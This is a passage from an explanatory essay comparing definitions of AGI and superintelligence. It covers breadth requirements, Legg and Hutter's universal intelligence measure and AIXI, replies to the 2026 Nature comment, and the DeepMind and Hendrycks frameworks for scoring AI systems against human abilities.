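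In this version, a system can become superintelligent before it counts as AGI, because many definitions of superintelligence require only "virtually all" tasks. If nine out of ten tasks are enough, the system becomes superintelligent at year 8, two years before it would count as AGI under an "all tasks" rule. This could happen if we combine Hassabis's standard for AGI, "all the cognitive capabilities humans have", with Bostrom's for superintelligence, "virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* avoids the problem by requiring less breadth for AGI than for ASI.

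Requiring superintelligence on every task would not work either, because people can already do some tasks as well as they can be done. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be far better at it.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI must progress from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of chatbots as "savant systems", superhuman at some things and deficient at others. Schneider points out that matching an ordinary person task by task would mean making these systems worse at some things while improving them at others. Nobody has a reason to make them worse, so AI may never pass through a stage where it is roughly human in every respect.

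Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that lopsided superhuman systems are much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. If they are right, the weakest abilities might never catch up. AI would then never meet a strict definition of either AGI or ASI, however powerful it became. They add that any way of listing and weighting the tasks is arbitrary, as is true of the ten above. A different ten would give different dates, although the task AI does worst would still determine when it met the "all" standard.

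### Expert at everything

In the ten-task example, the system matches or beats the best human on every task at year 7, two years after it qualifies as AGI under "all" and two years before superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* does not explain why expert-level breadth would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. The likely reason is that no single human has it. As Yampolskiy notes, one person can learn only a small share of all fields, and people cannot copy skills from one head to another. Software could, in theory, hold everyone's skills at once.

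Other authors also place a system that can do all tasks above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against a well-educated individual and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people, which it calls a "superhuman aggregate". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "full AGI" for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, but also labels that system "super-human".

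How superhuman this breadth would be in practice depends on the problem. The system would translate a contract only as well as a professional translator. But to plan a trial of a new drug, a company would normally need a doctor, a statistician and a lawyer, who would spend much of their time explaining their fields to one another. A system with all three kinds of expertise could skip the explanations and might notice a connection that the three would miss. Still, three people can plan a drug trial, so the system's advantage would mostly be speed and convenience.

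The report's standard for ASI is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. A single expert-level system would fall far short of that, but a million copies of it might come close. The report notes that AI systems can be copied along with everything they have learned, and that today's models can take in several books in seconds. It also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A system with expert breadth could therefore become superintelligent without improving at any individual task, if its copies worked together well.

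Whether requiring all tasks turns AGI into superintelligence also depends on cost. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that can reproduce human abilities regardless of cost from one that can do so as cheaply as a human worker. If one expert-level system cost ten billion dollars a year to run, nobody could afford to run a million of them.

### The case against "all"

The best-known recent argument for a looser standard is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. They define general intelligence broadly, as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and conclude that large language models already have it. They argue that people demand things of AI that they would never demand of one another.

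Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, lists four things that, according to the comment, general intelligence does not require. It does not have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields, or master every task, since no individual does. It also does not have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. Chen told her that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. The comment also mentions that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people lack this ability.

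An "all tasks" rule asks for more than most people can do, even when the standard on each task is only the median. Very few people would match a system that scores exactly 0, the median, on all ten tasks. If the ten abilities were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would reach the median on every task. People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher, but it would shrink as the list grew from ten tasks to hundreds.

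Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than people require before they consider each other generally intelligent. AI has since produced results that come close to the third. *From AGI to ASI* lists several, including a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

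Three years earlier, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar case for much weaker models in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They considered these models general in their topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, such as text and images. Most importantly, a user could describe a new task in ordinary words, or give a few examples, and the model would attempt it. Earlier systems could do only what their engineers had planned for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

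Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they wrote that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project", and they took this as a reason to require less of AGI.

An "all tasks" rule can also disqualify a system from being AGI over a trivial failure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that an AI system could be a national security concern and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about mistakes that no human would make, such as an image classifier confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Optical illusions fool people, and those mistakes might look just as silly to a mind that wasn't fooled, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

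*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises performance-based definitions but concedes that they also have a reasonable practical defence. If a system does expert-quality work across a wide range of paid intellectual jobs, insisting on some further criterion can look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact".

### Replies to the *Nature* comment

In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected to Chen and colleagues' claim that a general intelligence does not need a body. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and they note that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They attribute the demand for a body to anthropocentric bias. Story replied that their own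 definition is anthropocentric because it refers to the tasks that humans can do, which include controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent, he wrote, but it would not meet their definition of AGI.

Story is right that the authors cannot use people as the standard and then dismiss part of what people do as bias. The damage is limited, however, because they wrote "almost all" and could treat motor control as an exception. Whether that exception is small is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that grasping something with five fingers takes intelligence. Researchers could test this by giving an AI system control of a device that people already operate remotely, such as a surgical robot. If the system failed where a surgeon using the same robot succeeded, the hardware could not explain the failure.

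The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the definition altogether. He asked readers to imagine a look-up table that contains a suitable response to anything a person might type. A program that only looked up entries in this table could do any task that someone can set and answer through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. No such table could exist, because thirty symbols allow about 10<sup>1477</sup> possible texts of a thousand characters, and the observable universe contains only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, because he only wants to show that good output does not prove intelligence. He argues that how a system produces its answers matters too, and that we know AI's process is very different from ours.

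Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by performance at all. The objection does not favour "all" over "most" or "many", since the look-up table would satisfy every one of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already argued that if a system can pass a test without being intelligent, the solution is a better test. Unsolved problems make a good test, because an AI system that refutes an open conjecture is clearly not looking up a refutation that nobody knew. A look-up table is therefore a poor model of current AI, although this does not answer Maudlin's point of principle.

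Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, also argues that behaviour is not enough to show intelligence. Chen and colleagues judge both people and language models by their output, as if both were black boxes. But engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle fully explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent. There is no such alternative explanation for what people do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, roughly the theory that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of.

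Vannacci's argument proves too much, because it implies that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain in full. The explanation it relies on is also incomplete. "It predicts the next piece of text" explains why a model produces text, but not why the text contains a correct proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Erika Johnson that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

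The reply most relevant to breadth is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, the longer version of another response in *Nature*. They argue that "general" originally meant competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests cannot establish this. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. People and models often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even if the uncertainty was stated in the material.

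This objection is more useful than the look-up table, because researchers can test for the problem and it would cause failures in real work. It also gives reason to doubt that counting tasks is enough, since a system could pass every task on a long list of familiar ones and still be unreliable on the next unfamiliar one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing about mathematics. They played down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were just obscure. The charge of obscurity does not apply to the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century.

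Some writers think the question is badly posed. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, takes a similar view of ChatGPT and treats superintelligence as the more important distinction.

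### The case for "all"

Looser definitions have problems too. AI Impacts considered calling a machine human-level if it was "competitive with a human", even if it had some abilities that people lack and lacked some that people have. They found this hard to define meaningfully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that measure a microscope might be superhuman. Definitions that count tasks have a related weakness. They treat all tasks as interchangeable, so a system that can do nine tasks out of ten may seem nearly complete even if the tenth is the most important.

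Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person one day, and a system can do nine of them instantly. The job now takes one day instead of ten, and further improvement on those nine steps will not shorten it. If nobody is available to do the tenth step, the job does not get done.

Learning on the job may be a missing ability of this kind. Within a few months, a new accountant learns which clients send their receipts late, which of the firm's spreadsheets contains an error and what the boss means by "soon". A system that retained nothing from one day to the next would start each day without this knowledge, however much it knew about accounting. Keeping notes and rereading them would help with the spreadsheet, but probably less with the many small judgements that people never think to write down. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),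 tests of models up to GPT-5 found critical deficits in foundational abilities such as long-term memory.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that how quickly and efficiently a system learns new skills matters more than which skills it already has. Chen and colleagues disagree. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they admit that language models need far more examples than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as one who took a year. That holds for skills already learned, but a player who needs ten years to learn a different game can't do a job that requires it next month.

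A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on a philosophy blog, discusses legal scholars' finding that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The contributor thinks this is because the models learn from written opinions, while judges often have reasons they do not write down. These unwritten reasons can determine who wins, yet a list of legal tasks might not include them.

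Initiative is another candidate. Will Conner, who also commented on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it always answered correctly, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. They may be right about intelligence, but many definitions of AGI concern work, and some work, such as running a project for a year, requires initiative.

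These examples support a definition that requires most tasks plus certain specified abilities, such as learning on the job, better than they support one that requires all tasks. They concern a few important abilities, and nobody's work depends on every human skill. How much the two definitions differ depends on how far behind the specified abilities are. In the ten-task example, a system that needs a bare majority of tasks, including learning, becomes AGI at year 1 if learning is the task that starts at −0.5, but not until year 5, the same as under "all", if learning is the task that starts at −2.5.

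## Intelligence as an average over all computable tasks

Most definitions of AGI depend on a choice of tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid that choice by counting every computable task. Their measure gives a single number to any agent, whether a person, a chess program or a fly. It turns their phrase about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments" into a formula that covers every environment a program can describe.

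### How the measure works

In this theory, an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. The environment determines when rewards arrive, so it includes the task as well as the setting.

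The formula for an agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score, and E is the set of all computable environments. The sum Σ has one term for each environment μ in E. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has a high K because the program has to contain more or less the whole string.

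The term 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit in the environment's program. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A longer formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents that expect simple patterns.

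### Three environments and two agents

Suppose that only three environments exist, with unrealistically short programs. One agent is a chess specialist and the other is a general learner.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | General learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 16/64 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 8/64 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

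The specialist scores (16 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.0)/64, which is about 0.05. The general learner scores (16 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1)/64, or about 0.28. A perfect agent would score 25/64, about 0.39.

Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. It takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The crude learner scores higher because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any task, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

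### What follows from using an average

Strength on some tasks can make up for weakness on others. If the general learner forgot how to play chess altogether, its score would fall by 0.1/64. Raising its reward in the coin game from 0.80 to 0.81 would more than make up for that. An "all tasks" rule allows no such compensation. In the earlier example of ten tasks, a plain average of the system's scores reaches the median human after six months, but the system meets the "all tasks" rule only after five years.

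However, these weights are very different from the ones most people would choose. A realistic description of chess takes far more than six bits. Even a 1,000-bit program, about as long as 125 typed characters, would give its environment a weight of roughly 10<sup>−301</sup>, and a description of a lawyer's job would be much longer. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Such an agent could probably learn law, but being unable to would barely lower its score.

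The scale also has no mark for human level. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would fall on it. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Even if the median human's score were known, the formula would give it no special significance.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

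AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment and that simpler ones are more probable. After each observation, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs given evidence. It then considers every possible course of action and takes the step with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when the information is likely to increase its later reward, and stops exploring when it is sure enough.

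AIXI is the best agent on average, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's self-driving system starts with much knowledge about roads and AIXI starts with none. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a specialised algorithm may also beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually win as the set grows broader, given the same training data.

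Nobody can build AIXI. It needs the value of K, and no program can compute K for every case, because some of the shorter candidate programs keep running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Even if K were known, the planning would take an impossible amount of computation. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but *From AGI to ASI* notes that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

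### Why Google DeepMind settled for loose thresholds

*From AGI to ASI* takes from this theory the idea that intelligence is a continuum from simple learners up to AIXI. It argues that the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin therefore do not matter much, as long as the gap between them is large. Similarly, a geographer can study how villages grow into cities without fixing the population at which a village becomes a town.

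This is reasonable for a report about possible routes from AGI to ASI. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether a particular system is AGI, as the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have had to do. The report also bases its working definitions on the median human and large groups of experts rather than deriving them from the formula, and it says that its use of the score is "not literal". Ten thousand experts would plausibly score far higher than a median human, but nobody has calculated either score.

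The report also considers the objection that all computable tasks are too many, and suggests restricting them to tasks of "current and future human interest". A hard restriction would exclude all other tasks, and AIXI would lose many of its optimality guarantees. A soft restriction would keep every task but make the interesting ones more probable. Either would bring the measure much closer to what people mean by AGI, but someone would have to decide what interests humans now and what will interest them in the future, which is the kind of choice the original measure was supposed to avoid.

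### The choice of programming language

The original measure does not entirely avoid it either. The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, which is determined by the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs it. Changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translation program, which is harmless for many purposes. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

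In a language where chess is a built-in command, chess takes two bits and the coin game six, so the two tasks swap weights. This reverses the ranking without any change to either agent. The specialist's score rises to 16.9/64, about 0.26, and the general learner's falls to 7.2/64, about 0.11.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. Another puts AIXI's score close to zero, if AIXI keeps using its original machine. To show this, they describe an environment where the first move AIXI would make leads to no reward for ever, and any other first move leads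 to full reward for ever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. With a weight of 99.9%, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999, so even whether scores form a continuum depends on the choice of machine.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter also showed that this is true of every agent, however stupid, because there is always some environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes all other behaviour.

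One can object that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. They describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how short a program each needs to imitate the others, and found that none exists. Requiring a short translation to some accepted machine does not help, because somebody still has to choose the accepted machine. If the reference machine is an ordinary programming language, the crude learner would very probably still score higher than Deep Blue, but the ranking of two closely matched broad systems could depend on which language is chosen.

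### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorem, a well-known result in learning theory, seems to make general intelligence impossible. It states that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict whether the next is 0 or 1. If all sixteen four-digit binary sequences are equally likely, the first three digits give no information about the fourth, so every method of prediction is right half the time.

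*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, uses the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. It lists Legg and Hutter's definition among those it calls "not feasible". But Legg and Hutter had replied to this objection in 2007. The theorem assumes that all problems count equally, whereas their measure gives simple ones more weight. Since 0000 has a shorter program than 0001 in any ordinary language, a learner that predicts 0 after seeing 000 does better than chance under their measure.

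The paper also argues, without needing the theorem, that a system which spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. This would be decisive if each task had to be learned separately, but learning to read helps with law, medicine and cookery, and the paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure. A system built only to predict protein shapes will probably outdo one that must also fold laundry. But most definitions of AGI require human-level performance, which a generalist could reach even if every specialist beat it.

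The paper also denies that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standards of computers, and people cannot navigate by echoes as some animals do. Hassabis objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have little of each and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That is a fair answer to Hassabis. The point about Carlsen is weaker, because losing to a computer at chess does not reduce the number of things a person can do.

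### Measuring how fast a system learns

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning that a system can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. Progress is measured by how quickly the system learns. Although the proposal rejects generality, its definition is still very broad. It covers "any task humans can do", which is as broad as the strictest definitions of AGI, and the requirement to exceed humans sets a level of performance closer to ASI.

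Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying more training data or building in the answers.

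Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation, the ability to deal with situations unlike earlier ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position has none, because no position is new to it. An image classifier has a little if it recognises cats in photographs it was not trained on. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have much more. Chollet reserves "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new kinds of task across the range of human experience. The tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who know what is in a test can prepare the system for it. Adding more tasks to a published test therefore does not make it a test of generality. His own test, ARC-AGI, uses unfamiliar puzzles for this reason.

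Legg and Hutter explicitly exclude computational efficiency from their definition. They write that if a rat could reason as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure does favour agents that learn from little experience, because slow learners miss rewards while working out what to do. Their disagreement with Chollet is therefore mostly about which tasks count. He limits them to human experience and does not consider universality a reasonable goal for AI.

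Learning is probably not the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning but accepts that such learning is one manifestation of it. A clear advantage of defining AGI by learning is that it seems closer to what people mean when they call humans general, since no adult can do most jobs today, but many could learn any one of hundreds.

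Comparing systems by how fast they learn does not remove the need to weight tasks. Suppose one system learns law in a day and chemistry in a month, and another does the reverse. Which one learns faster overall depends on how much weight each subject gets. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* restricts the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", but leaves the definition of utility to others.

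### Can a definition do without weights?

*The Relativity of AGI* formalizes the dependence on weights in a series of theorems. In its framework, a claim that a system is AGI must specify a family of tasks, a distribution (the probability of each task), a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The system must also meet nine conditions, including breadth, robustness and the ability to apply what it learned on one task to another. According to the paper, claims that a system is AGI and forecasts of when AGI will arrive are undefined if they omit the distribution.

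Some of the theorems prove less than the paper's summary suggests. One shows that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the probability on a single task that the system does well, and then on a single task that it does badly. The proof is valid, but nobody would measure generality with one task, and it doesn't show whether sensible distributions would give different results.

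Another theorem is supposed to show that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and succeeds on 99%, more than 4% of the probability would have to move to tasks it fails before it stopped qualifying as AGI. Only a system that barely qualifies is as fragile as the summary implies. The paper's proof that no system can be robust against every kind of disturbance has a similar flaw, because it works only if the definition allows no failures.

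The paper also argues that no program can certify AGI, citing Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. This would rule out an examiner that is right about all possible systems, but it would not prevent anyone from collecting strong evidence about one system. The theorem also probably does not apply under the paper's own budgets. If the list of tasks is finite and every attempt has a time limit, an examiner can run all the attempts and count the successes.

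*The Relativity of AGI* shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the average score a system is guaranteed under every probability distribution is its score on its worst task, because one possible distribution puts all the probability there. Requiring a system to be general under every weighting is therefore the same as adopting the "all tasks" rule. By this standard, the chess specialist and the general learner tie at 0.1. The specialist gets that score in the coin game and the maze, and the general learner gets it at chess. Refusing to choose weights hides an obvious difference between the two agents.

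Theory can show that a score over "all tasks" needs a weighting, but not which weighting is right. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity because they want to compare agents of every kind without favouring humans. An economist who wants to predict unemployment could reasonably weight them by wages, as OpenAI's charter roughly does, and a safety regulator might weight them by the harm a system could cause. The same system could be general by one of these measures and narrow by another without any error in the mathematics.

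## Scoring AI systems against human abilities

Legg later moved away from weighting every computable task. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that the choice of reference machine had remained an unresolved part of his universal measure. He thought the most natural solution was to emphasise the kinds of environment people live in and take human intelligence as the reference point. Researchers do this by giving AI systems a set of tests, comparing the results with human performance and combining them by some rule. That rule determines whether "general" means many, most or all tasks.

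### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues combined the two degrees of breadth and five levels of performance mentioned earlier into a grid. The table gives their levels and some of their 2023 examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
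| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None (this would be ASI) |

The fifth version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* changes "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

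In 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming. They were still at Level 1 overall because they were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right.

AGI and ASI are in the same column of the grid, so they differ mainly in level. Morris and colleagues expected ASI to be somewhat broader as well, because it might do things no human can, such as communicating with animals.

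The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For translating a Japanese contract, the 50th percentile is the level of a middling translator, not of the median adult. *From AGI to ASI* equates its own AGI, a system at the level of the median human, with "Competent AGI", but the two standards differ greatly for skills most people lack.

The grid is much less precise about breadth. A Competent AGI must reach its level on "most cognitive tasks". Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues write that a system qualifies if it passes the majority of some future benchmark, but that the pass mark will probably be "a very high percentage", though not 100%. Testers can also show that a system is not AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, which is close to an "all tasks" rule. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet some of these requirements and fail others.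 Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and called the right percentage an open research question. They did insist that the tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, so their position is close to requiring most tasks plus certain specified abilities.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates generality on a five-level scale. An agent at the fourth level works successfully in most human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth does so in all of them.

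### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor to the grid, with Morris and Legg again among the co-authors. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

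Testers would give an AI system private tasks for each faculty, so that its developers could not train it on the answers. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the testers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed. The result would be a profile of ten percentages with no overall score.

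This moves the breadth requirement from "most" to something close to "all". Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Within a faculty, though, strengths can make up for weaknesses if testers combine the results of all the tasks. For example, a system could be very poor at telling speakers apart by voice and still score above the median for perception.

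The comparison group has also changed, from adults who have the skill to adults in general. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a lawyer, so a system could outperform 99% of a sample of adults on legal questions and still know less about law than most lawyers. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a system that reached the 99th percentile in every faculty.

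The paper does not yet rate any real system. It shows profiles of three hypothetical ones because good tests are missing for much of its list of abilities, particularly learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, gives real systems a single score. A system that scores 100% matches a well-educated adult and counts as AGI. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which test results tend to go together. Almost all the major individual intelligence tests now draw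 on this theory.

| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
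| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
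| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and his co-authors have published no newer scores than these. In August 2026, the official page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although AI companies had released many stronger models by then.

The 100% standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree is not enough. They don't report what ordinary adults would score. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

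Researchers disagree about whether a system should get credit for working around a weakness. GPT-5 can take in very long texts, so a user can paste in last week's notes and the model will seem to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give no marks for them under long-term memory, because the method is expensive and fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated detail. Morris and colleagues wanted to judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. On their principle, notes are as good as memory if they get the same job done. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they recognize that tools can change which ability a test measures. If a system looks up the date of a battle on the internet, for example, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

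### Averages and minimums

GPT-5's total of 57% is an average across ten abilities, not the share of tasks it performs at human level. It got full marks for only two of the abilities and at least half marks for five. Its lowest score was 0.

Averaging the scores roughly corresponds to "most tasks", because strengths can make up for weaknesses, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. A system that was perfect at nine of the ten abilities but had no long-term memory would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Using the score on the weakest ability instead of the average corresponds to "all tasks".

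The geometric mean lies between the two. For ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1 out of 10 for memory storage | Nine perfect abilities and one zero |
|---|---|---|---|
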